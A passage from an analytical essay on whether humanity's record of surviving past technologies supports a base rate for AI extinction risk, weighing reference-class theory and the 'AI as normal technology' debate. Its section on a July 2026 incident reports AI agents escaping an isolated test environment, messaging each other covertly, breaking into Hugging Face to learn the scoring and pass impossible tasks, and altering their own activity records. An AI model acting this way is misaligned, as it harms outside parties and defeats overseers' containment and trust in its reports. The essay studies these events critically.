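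Salmon was concerned with real differences in probability, including ones that have not yet shown up in the record. By that standard the list is almost certainly not homogeneous, since fission is a greater threat to human survival than printing, but the record is too short to show it. If each of the three dangerous technologies had a 30% chance of ending humanity and the other seven had none, humanity would still have a 34% chance of surviving all ten. Roth and Tolbert point out that homogeneity is a claim about every possible way of dividing a class, so nobody can verify it with a finite amount of data, even for a class of millions.

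Anyone who follows Salmon has to divide technologies by what they know about how each one works. People who believe that the ability to form plans affects the chance of extinction will find no past technologies in the homogeneous class that contains advanced AI, while people who believe it makes no difference can keep a much larger class. Salmon's rule makes this disagreement clear, but the record of past technologies cannot settle it.

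### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

Kyburg developed the most detailed set of rules over some forty years. He expressed each known frequency as a range, to allow for error, and two classes conflict if neither range lies inside the other. As Peden sets out the final version, there are three rules, to be applied in this order:

1. Richness: where two figures conflict, prefer the one that takes account of how the case was selected.
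2. Specificity: if figures still conflict and one class is part of the other, prefer the narrower class.
3. Precision: among the figures that remain, use the narrowest range if it lies inside all the others. If none does, use the shortest range that covers them all.

The most familiar criterion is specificity. If about 1.5% of all fish are goldfish but about 45% of the fish in Tank 7 are, a fish in Tank 7 has about a 45% chance of being a goldfish.

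Kyburg (1989), in *Beyond Specificity*, uses a room of caged birds to explain why specificity is not enough. Nine cages hold one sparrow and two penguins each, and a tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. Of the 200 birds, 90% can fly. But if someone picks a cage at random and then a bird from that cage, there is a 60% chance it will be a penguin, because nine of the ten cages contain mostly penguins.

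Lists of technologies can mislead in the same way. Comin and Hobijn's dataset has 44 entries from health care, which are like the crowded cage of sparrows. Its overall record would be a good guide only if the next technology were equally likely to resemble any entry. If new technologies arise more as if a field were picked first and then a technology within it, the crowded fields count for too much. To apply the richness rule properly, we would need to know how new technologies arise and how often each field produces one, and none of the lists records all of this.

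Surprisingly, applying the other two rules to the narrowed lists selects the broadest class. The ranges are 0 to 26%, 0 to 63%, 0 to 95% and 0 to 100%. Each lies inside the next, so by Kyburg's definition they do not conflict and the specificity rule does not apply. The precision rule then selects the narrowest range, which comes from the full list of ten technologies. Padding that list would narrow the range further, to 0 to 0.3% for a thousand independent inventions with a clean record.

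Kyburg's rules give some help to a defender of the argument from survived technologies, because a critic must do more than say that AI is different and that nobody knows how dangerous technologies of its kind are. The critic has to give a reason to think that their risk lies outside the range for the broad class, for example that it is at least 30%. The ranges would then conflict, and specificity would favour the narrower class, as it does for the ticket from the top of the urn.

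Some dispute that a precise figure for a broad class should be preferred to a vague one for a narrow class. Wallmann, in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, argues that the solution Kyburg developed with Choh Man Teng leads to unreasonable probabilities. The padded list of a thousand inventions is a good reason to be suspicious of preferring the precise figure, because most of those inventions could not have ended humanity in any circumstances, yet adding them appears to show that AI is safe.

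### When the classes only overlap

The rules give less help when neither class is part of the other. Franklin quotes an example about a man named Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher. If 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has counted Texan philosophers, it is unclear what to think about Jones's wealth. Kyburg and Teng would say that his chance of being a millionaire is somewhere between 1% and 99%. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, proposes a formula that gives a single number. With frequencies *r* and *s* in the two classes, the chance is

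*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)),

which is 50% for Jones.

Thorn intended the formula for accurately known frequencies, and it gives a strange answer with rough estimates like those for technologies. The estimate was 12.5% for technologies with a plausible route to extinction and 10% for those that can spread by themselves. The formula combines these into 1.6%, which is lower than the 4.5% for technologies in general, so two traits that each seemed to call for more caution together make AI look safer. This happens because the formula treats 50% as neutral, so any figure below that counts as evidence of safety.

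Devanesan uses a medical example to explain why we should distrust any general formula. A doctor may know what each of two drugs does alone, but when a patient takes both, the effects may add up, cancel out or cause a new harm. Devanesan argues that the doctor has no rational way to arrive at a probability without some knowledge of how the drugs interact. The same applies to a technology that is both powerful and able to plan, since the danger may come mainly from the combination.

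### Cheng's model selection

Edward Cheng, an American law professor, studied the problem as it arises in court. Suppose a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant compares her with smokers. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) argues that choosing between these classes is the same task as choosing between statistical models, for which statisticians already have methods.

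His example is a graph of students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very wiggly curve fits every point but also fits the random noise, so it predicts badly for new students. An overly broad reference class resembles the line and an overly narrow one resembles the wiggly curve. Statisticians balance the two errors with formulas that reward fit and penalise complexity. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

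AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*.

Here *k* is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and *L* is the probability of the data when those quantities take the values that make it highest. A lower score is better.

We can use it to compare three ways of dividing the sample list. The right-hand column covers the hypothetical case where one of the three dangerous technologies had caused the outcome.

| Model | AIC with ten safe cases | AIC if one of the dangerous three had failed |
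|---|---|---|
| One failure rate for all ten | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Separate rates for the dangerous three and the other seven | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| A separate rate for each technology | 20.0 | 20.0 |

On the actual record, the single rate scores better. But every model fits a record with no failures perfectly by setting its failure rates to zero, so the scores consist entirely of the penalty for complexity. Splitting an alphabetical list of the ten names in the middle would also have scored 4.0. With no failures, the criterion selects the broadest class regardless of what the technologies are. One failure among the dangerous three would have narrowly reversed the result, but ten cases are too few for the formula to be reliable.

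Franklin thought Cheng's approach workable but preferred the simpler method of finding which features of past cases correlate with the outcome and using the class of cases that share them. This runs into the same obstacle, since nothing can correlate with an outcome that has never varied. Franklin also allowed the use of prior knowledge about which features matter. In one of Cheng's cases, a court had to estimate how much heroin a Nigerian smuggler named Charles Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips through a New York airport. It used the average for other Nigerian smugglers caught there and ignored Shonubi's day job as a toll collector, reasonably assuming that the job was irrelevant. Franklin wanted a committee of experts or cross-examination to test such assumptions.

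Lowering the outcome threshold from extinction to global catastrophe would give these methods more data, because the record probably contains some failures at that level. But they would then select a class that predicts catastrophes well, which might not be the right class for predicting extinction.

Cheng acknowledged that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but he wrote that a court only has to decide which of the two sides has proposed the better class. The dispute about AI also has two sides, each with its own class, but it lacks the body of past cases with both outcomes that a court would need.

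### Many predictions and a single case

Statistical methods work much better when the same people or programs make thousands of predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two computer models that predict which patients will need to return within twelve weeks. Both models are accurate on average, overall and within every group the hospital has thought to check, but they often disagree about individual patients, which looks like the reference class problem repeated thousands of times.

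Their solution is to use the disagreements as new reference classes. The hospital gathers the patients whom one model rates more than five percentage points higher than the other does, and checks how many came back. The two models' averages for this group differ by more than five points, so at least one model must be wrong by more than 2.5 points. The hospital corrects that model, which makes it more accurate overall, and then looks for another group. Because errors cannot fall below zero, the process eventually ends, with the models agreeing to within five points on at least 95% of patients. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this would take about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 patient records, which is realistic for a large health system.

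They say explicitly that the method does not solve the problem for a single individual. Even after all the corrections, the models may give conflicting predictions for one patient in twenty, and Alice may be that patient. Advanced AI is a single case too. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 4.5% and another at 33%, there is no large group of advanced AIs whose outcomes would show which was wrong.

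The forecasters could still test themselves on other questions, such as how many deaths a new technology will cause in its first ten years. With enough of these questions, they could find that one of them habitually exaggerates danger, which would be a reason to trust the other more. But this inference depends on the assumption that people who forecast ordinary accidents well also forecast human extinction well, and both forecasters might misjudge technologies unlike any before.

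### Whether "technology" supports prediction

All these rules assume that someone has already excluded absurd classes. Cheng's example of a class no jury would accept is women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan. Thorn excludes artificially constructed classes from his account but offers no formal test for recognising them. Goodman showed in 1955 why such a test is hard to find.

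Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and people first examine it before 2030, or if it is blue and they do not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If the green pattern continues, emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green, but if the grue pattern continues, they will be blue. The evidence fits both patterns equally well, yet only the first prediction is sensible. Goodman used the term "projectible" for words like "green", whose past cases support predictions about new ones. His explanation was that "green" has a long history of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none.

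The record of technologies also fits more than one pattern. All ten entries on the sample list are instances of both "technologies do not end humanity" and "technologies that cannot form plans do not end humanity". Only the broader pattern predicts that humanity will survive the first powerful technology that can form plans. Unlike "grue", "cannot form plans" is an ordinary description, so we cannot dismiss the narrower pattern as contrived.

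There is still a good case that "technology" is projectible. People build technologies for their own purposes and do not want to die, so they have reason to notice dangers and fix them. Most technologies need operators, fuel and repairs, which gives people many chances to stop. Accidents also tend to start small. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state passed rules for boilers, and American engineers published a national code about ten years later. The ozone treaty came about in a similar way, on a larger scale. If humanity has survived so many different technologies because of how people manage them, then their variety strengthens the prediction that it will survive new ones, because the same habits have worked on fire, steam and chemicals.

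The first argument against so broad a class is that these technologies have little in common physically. Arthur defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, so his definition covers printing presses and hydrogen bombs because of what people want from them, not because of how they could cause harm. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a related point about jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested so far was jadeite, the tests are no guide to nephrite. Goodman's explanation does not favour "technology" either. Insurers predict accidents from the records of boilers or airliners, and none would use the safety record of technologies in general to price cover for a nuclear power station.

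The two sides are partly explaining different entries on the list. Printing never had the power to end humanity, and the same is true of steam engines and probably of all seven technologies without a plausible route to extinction. Surviving them is no evidence that human correction works against a threat of that size. Humanity needed correction, restraint or luck only for synthetic chemicals, nuclear fission and genetic engineering. A defender who relies on people's ability to correct their mistakes therefore has mainly three cases as evidence, for which the Jeffreys estimate is 12.5%, or 18% with partial credit for the two open records. The defender also has to assume that people will get a warning from accidents small enough to survive.

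## Deciding whether advanced AI belongs in the class

Advanced AI is certainly a technology by Arthur's broad definition, but so is a machine built to kill everyone. Classifying AI as a technology is therefore easy, but it has little bearing on the risk and does not guarantee that AI's first accidents will be small enough to survive. It is harder to determine whether AI shares the traits that made fire, printing and fission survivable.

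### A test for shared traits

One way to find out takes three steps:

1. Name a trait that helps explain why humanity survived earlier technologies. A technology without the trait should be more dangerous for lacking it.
2. Check that the technologies on the list had the trait, especially those that could have ended humanity.
3. Check whether advanced AI has it.

The trait "people made it" fails at step 1. AI and all ten technologies on the sample list have it, but the killing machine does too, so it doesn't explain why humanity survived the ten. The table applies the test to five more plausible traits.

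| Trait | Did the listed technologies have it? | Does advanced AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the power to end humanity | Seven of the ten | This is what people disagree about |
| Depends on something scarce | Nuclear weapons do, and few others | Only partly, through advanced chips |
| Causes small accidents before large ones | Most, including steam power | So far |
| Spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt | Most | Disputed |
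| Does not find ways round attempts to contain it | Nearly all, though living things can evolve resistance | Not reliably, on evidence from 2026 |

Humanity survived most of the technologies on the sample list because they lacked the power to end it. That trait does not help a defender, because anyone who could show that AI lacks this power would not need to count other technologies. The remaining traits matter more, because they might explain how people survived technologies that were dangerous. Nobody knows how much each trait contributed, so the test does not produce a number, but it does show what someone is relying on when they say that AI does or does not belong in the class.

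### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Its main premises are:

1. A technology changes the world when people put it to use, not when researchers invent it.
2. Putting it to use takes decades, because firms have to build products, workers have to change their habits and regulators have to be satisfied, above all where mistakes are costly.
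3. The delay gives people and institutions time to find problems and stay in control.
4. AI is following this pattern.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still cause great upheaval. Companies once competed by neglecting safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that each race ended once regulation made companies bear the costs. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo has outlasted its more aggressive rival Cruise.

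They apply similar reasoning to the fear that an AI system will pursue its goal in a disastrously literal way. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let such a system make important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation of past survival that might also apply to AI. It depends on people deciding when a technology is reliable enough to be given more power. A bare count of survived technologies lacks such an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't provide a count or put a probability on extinction.

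People who place AI in this class often add that every generation has thought its own technology exceptional. A long history of false alarms does make a new alarm very weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the alarm evidence of safety. Suppose people raise the alarm about every technology that would end humanity and about nine in ten of those that would not. An alarm then multiplies the odds of disaster by 1/0.9, which raises the Jeffreys estimate for the eleventh technology on the list from 4.5% to 5.0%. An alarm would lower the estimate only if people raised the alarm more often about harmless technologies than about deadly ones.

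*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes an example from chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Levy's scepticism served him well until the machines improved, and nobody could have told from his record when that would happen.

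The same essay's main objection is that electricity is the wrong comparison, because earlier tools helped people act on what they had thought out, whereas AI does some of the thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence, and that people who use AI gain power along with it. This reply holds as long as the people contribute something to the partnership. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, human-computer chess teams lost their advantage over computers alone in about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines dominate in chess, but think that in many other fields people already perform about as well as the world's unpredictability allows.

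In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes the premise that slow adoption will delay AI's dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly use simple statistical formulas for prediction. The group replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. More importantly for the risk of extinction, it expects the companies that develop AI to be the first to use it heavily, to speed up their own research. If the danger arises inside those companies, slow adoption elsewhere won't delay it.

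Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed what they claim. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but called AI abnormal as a source of danger, because some of its abilities surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. They said their case about misuse had never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. It depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. They also argued against trying to restrict AI in the way that nuclear weapons have been restricted. Those controls worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, they said, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. This also matters for counting survived technologies, because one of the reasons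 humanity survived nuclear weapons, the most dangerous entry on the list, would not apply to AI.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves, though that possibility did not worry him much. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also chose not to describe what comes after the fairly advanced AI they discuss. Someone can therefore accept everything they say about the next decade or two and still have no view about systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work.

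### A weapon or an alien mind

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected to the class itself in July 2023. She called "technology" a bucket error, Anna Salamon's term for treating several different things as one. In Salamon's example, a little girl who misspells a word runs off in tears because she thinks the mistake means she can't be a writer. Elmore thought people who generalise about technology make a similar error, because a plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor for diabetics have so little in common that the good done by some predicts nothing about the rest.

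Elmore also argued that AI fits other categories just as well. One could call it a weapon or, once it reaches human level, an alien mind, and these categories suggest quite different forecasts. She asked what anyone gains by insisting that AI is really a technology. She noticed that people who praise technological progress tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without obviously holding the world back.

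Her point about the breadth of the class is a good one, since it is hard to name a trait shared by hair clips and hydrogen bombs that would explain why humanity survived both. The new labels are less helpful. Calling AI a weapon makes it seem more dangerous but doesn't change the base rate, because humanity has survived every weapon so far, and gunpowder and nuclear fission are already on the sample list. "Alien mind" has no past cases unless one substitutes animal species that met a more intelligent one, which is the class that Alexander set against Cowen's examples.

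Elmore wanted people to ask directly how a more intelligent system could harm them and whether it would, rather than rest the case on either label. She kept reference classes for narrower questions, such as predicting what a new machine-learning model will be able to do from what other models can do. This is sensible advice, but following it means giving up on a base rate for extinction.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, agreed with most of this but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb. He compared it with the rule that lying is bad. Some lies are justified, but he uses the rule to remind himself that he needs strong evidence before telling one. He also suspected that people are biased against whatever is new, even though they happily use what was new ten years ago, and that this bias affects how they see AI.

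Barnett's rule is reasonable, but it is about whether a technology usually does more good than harm, while the argument from survived technologies is about the worst case. Another participant imagined a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a wonderful future. AI would then probably be good, as the rule predicts, but the risk would still be far too high. Barnett also thought the risk to humanity's existence was too high, and he supported regulation. He and Elmore disagreed more about whether AI is an exception to the rule than about how dangerous it is.

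Another commenter went further and argued that we must use the broad class because we know so little. Nobody had built human-level AI, so nobody had the evidence to place it in a narrow class such as self-replicating bioweapons. The commenter added that the broad class has more examples, which makes an estimate more reliable, and that past information is all anyone has. They compared the decision to accepting a bone-marrow transplant that kills up to 66% of patients when the untreated disease kills 100%. A patient can't know in advance whether they will survive the transplant, but should still accept it.

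A critic can't simply invent a frightening class and assign AI to it, but the transplant example works against the commenter's conclusion. Those death rates come from patients who had the same disease and the same treatment, which is a narrow class. Adding everyone who has ever had a medical procedure, from ear-piercing to vaccination, would not improve the estimate. People also know that AI can form plans, and discarding that knowledge to get a longer list would break Carnap's requirement to use all the evidence.

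### No usable class

A year before *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no reference class for extinction from AI is good enough to give a probability. A forecast from past cases is accurate only to the extent that the process that produced them resembles the one that will produce the new case. With coin tosses, the resemblance is almost perfect. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is tolerable. Political events are harder to match to past cases. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

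Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI lies well beyond such cases. They mention attempts to use animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. They argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

They also think the usual alternatives to a reference class fail. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the small ones to the large. No comparable theory connects today's AI to extinction. That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by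 2100, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%. A good record on ordinary questions does not help much here, because someone who never gives any event less than a 1% chance will score almost as well on elections and prices as someone who can tell 1% from one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a number nobody can explain does not provide one. One objection is that governments have to act anyway, and a minister who ignores every estimate because none is reliable will in practice treat the risk as small. Their later work answers this by favoring measures that are worth having at almost any level of risk. Stronger computer security and better screening of orders for dangerous biological material would protect against human attackers as well as against AI.

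Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts equally against optimists. If no reference class is good enough to support Alexander's 33%, none is good enough to support the 4.5% from the sample list. A defender who uses their argument against pessimistic forecasts therefore also has to stop drawing numbers from the survival record.

### Are the two essays consistent?

Narayanan and Kapoor deny in one essay that AI has a usable reference class, and in the other they draw on the history of steamboats and electricity. They evidently see no conflict, since *At a glance*, a guide to their writing, lists both among the foundational essays of a single framework.

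The 2024 and 2025 essays can reasonably be read as compatible. The 2024 essay accepts that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative insight, and objects only to turning them into probabilities, which the 2025 essay doesn't do. The two also concern different outcomes, and a reference class can be informative about one outcome but not another. Electricity, for example, may show how long firms take to reorganise around AI without showing anything about whether people could lose control of it.

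Some tension remains, though. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their 2025 scenario as the median outcome, which is a rough claim about probability. They also advise against drastic measures, advice that would be hard to justify to someone who thought the chance of extinction was 20%. They address this by classing catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions) as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research might tell us. Haldane's rule also allows for a risk of exactly zero.

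Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But the 2% was a good reason to keep measuring, and a risk isn't small just because someone may later show that it was zero. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that the uncertainty about AI looks more like the uncertainty about nuclear war, which this kind of measurement can't resolve.

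The essays are therefore consistent as long as nobody uses the second to supply the base rate that the first says is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people will stay in control is then an inside view, based on how they think organisations test and deploy AI. Evidence about what happens when organisations test AI can support or weaken that view.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents escaped this isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said that nobody had intended this and that it resulted from the models' attempts to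 solve the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view of the same events. Two staff at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that faults in the test made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could pass anyway. Some joined even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some also altered parts of their own activity records on a small scale.

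METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and lacked a small part of the communications. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Still, METR and OpenAI both report that the agents did things their operators had tried to prevent, and these limits don't cast doubt on that.

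Nearly all of the ten technologies don't look for ways around people's efforts to contain them. A fire may jump a firebreak in a strong wind, but not by searching for a way across. Pests and microbes come closest to an exception, since they evolve resistance to poisons and drugs, but they do so over generations and without a plan. A defender might instead try to explain past survival by saying that technologies act only as their operators direct. Taken literally, that trait fails step 2 of the test, because boilers explode and fires spread without anyone directing them to.

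The agents in July did look for ways round their restrictions, unlike a boiler fitted with a better valve. The sequence of events matters as much as the attack, because it shows a correction failing. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about an earlier run of the same test on 27 June, but staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down and added restrictions, then restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to communicate, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

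The computer scientist Cal Newport objects in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that stories about AI "going rogue" concern one specific type of AI system. He is right, and the incident is not evidence about a program that predicts sepsis. But the kind of advanced AI that matters for extinction can pursue goals over long periods, so these agents are more relevant than most of today's AI. OpenAI stresses that it had switched off some safeguards for the test, that the main model was a prototype it did not plan to release, and that the monitoring in its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. The incident therefore does not show that products on sale behave like this, but it is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the danger lies mainly in deployment, because these agents harmed another company before anyone had deployed them.

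Other critics say that software has no intentions and that the only intentions involved were those of the people who wrote the instructions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column about such reactions, replies that a company can be fully responsible for its models without fully controlling them. The trait test does not require a view about machine intentions, because whether a technology gets round containment is a question about behaviour. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare the incident with two more ordinary ones, in which one agent deleted a company's database and its backups, and another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. In each case the AI completed its task, but in a way its users had not wanted. The agents at OpenAI were obedient in one sense, since they were still trying to pass the test they had been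 set.

For the same reason, the incident is weak evidence about extinction. The reports describe agents pursuing a good score, and neither describes them as trying to harm people or take power for its own sake. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Like the nuclear near misses, the incident is evidence only about an early step towards catastrophe. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan told Mounk that he ranks extinction from AI with an alien landing, and that biological and nuclear war are the real existential risks. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

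How much the incident should change someone's estimate that AI will end humanity depends on how likely they thought such an incident was if AI were going to turn out safe. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in the two reports and still reach different estimates. Suppose both start from the sample list's 4.5% and think an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening if AI will eventually end humanity. If the first person gave it a 60% chance in a world where AI turns out safe, because early systems always misbehave, their estimate should rise only to 6.7%. If the second expected safe AI to respect containment from the start, and gave it a 10% chance, their estimate should rise to 30%.

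A defender who relies on human correction also needs accidents to be like this one, which people could survive and learn from. OpenAI has since announced tighter containment, monitoring and training. These measures amount to the kind of correction that made boilers safe only if they still work on more capable systems.

### Partial membership

On the trait test, AI resembles earlier technologies in some ways and not in others. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. If so, one can give the class a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, rather than counting AI as a full member or ignoring the class.

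The simplest interpretation is that *w* is the probability that AI shares whatever made the earlier technologies survivable. If it does, the record applies, and the Jeffreys estimate from the ten technologies is 4.5%. If it does not, the risk is some other figure, *q*, which has to come from elsewhere. The overall risk is

*w* × 4.5% + (1 − *w*) × *q*.

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to share the trait or not, and puts the risk at 30% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then half of 4.5% plus half of 30%, or about 17%. The table shows how this figure changes with the weight given to each case. It includes a more optimistic value of *q* for someone who thinks AI's ability to plan will make it easier to control, because it can understand and follow instructions.

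| Weight on the class of technologies | Risk if *q* is 1% | Risk if *q* is 30% | Risk if each past case counts as *w* of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 23.6% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The further *q* is from 4.5%, the more the weight matters. When *q* is 30%, each reduction of 0.1 in the weight adds about 2.5 percentage points to the risk, so even slight doubt about membership matters. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the other technologies gets an overall risk of 7.1%, of which 3 points come from the 10% of doubt. When *q* is 1%, the same doubt lowers the risk, since a technology can also differ from the others by being safer.

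The last column uses a method statisticians apply when they borrow data from an older, slightly different drug trial. Each past technology counts as a fraction *w* of a case, much as nuclear weapons counted as part of a finished trial, and the Jeffreys formula becomes 0.5/(10*w* + 1). We don't have to choose *q*, but only because the formula sets it implicitly. As *w* falls to zero, the risk rises to 50%, the uninformative estimate for a class with no cases. The method is reasonable when *w* is near 1, because the estimate still depends mostly on the cases, but misleading when *w* is near 0.

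The arithmetic doesn't determine the weight. The trait test can guide the choice, but the five traits shouldn't count equally, because some probably explain far more of humanity's survival than others. A person who thinks people survived fission mainly because uranium is scarce and bombs stay where they are put should choose a low weight. One who thinks cautious institutions were the main reason can choose a higher weight, but should lower it somewhat after the July 2026 incident. With *q* at 30%, lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the risk from 9.6% to 14.7%. Also raising *q* because of the incident would count the same evidence twice, unless the incident provided further evidence about how dangerous AI would be outside the class.

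## Comparing and combining rival reference classes

People often estimate *q*, the risk if AI does not belong with earlier technologies, from another reference class. The history of human evolution seems to give a high figure, and the history of false alarms a low one. Before choosing between such classes or averaging their figures, it helps to know when forecasts from past cases have worked.

### Where reference class forecasting has worked

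Reference class forecasting is a systematic way of taking an outside view, using data on past cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued for it in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Kahneman had once been on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years.

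The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes similar experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When researchers asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. In another experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning had only made people more optimistic.

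Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure for estimating building costs:

1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes, for example how far each project went over its budget.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, and set a budget that leaves an acceptable chance of overspending.

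Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had collected costs for 258 transport projects, and the rail projects among them overran by 45% on average. In 2004 consultants applied his method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had budgeted £320 million, but the consultants estimated from the past projects that reducing the chance of an overrun to one in five would require £400 million. The city eventually built a line that combined parts of two proposed routes, for £776 million. The promoters had clearly been too optimistic, but the outcome was not a clean test of the forecast.

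Forecasters can combine several past cases by weighting each one by its similarity to the new case. In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012), Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investments and film revenues, and found that this method improved on relying on a single remembered case. Suppose three earlier films took $20 million, $50 million and $200 million, and a forecaster rates their similarity to a new film at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The weighted average is about $44 million, compared with a plain average of $90 million.

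The same weighting is much less useful for the sample list. If the outcome is extinction, all ten cases are zeros, so their weighted average is zero whatever the weights. The weights only reduce the effective number of cases. Giving the three dangerous technologies a weight of 1 and the other seven a weight of 0.1 leaves 3.7 effective cases, for which the Jeffreys estimate is 10.6%.

Forecasts about curricula, essays, trams and films could draw on many finished cases with measured outcomes. Those outcomes varied, so a forecaster could see which features went with bad ones, and new cases kept arriving, so people could check the method itself. A count of survived technologies has only a few relevant cases, some of them still open, and every recorded result is survival. The method's success on tram lines is therefore a weak reason to trust it here.

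### Reference class tennis

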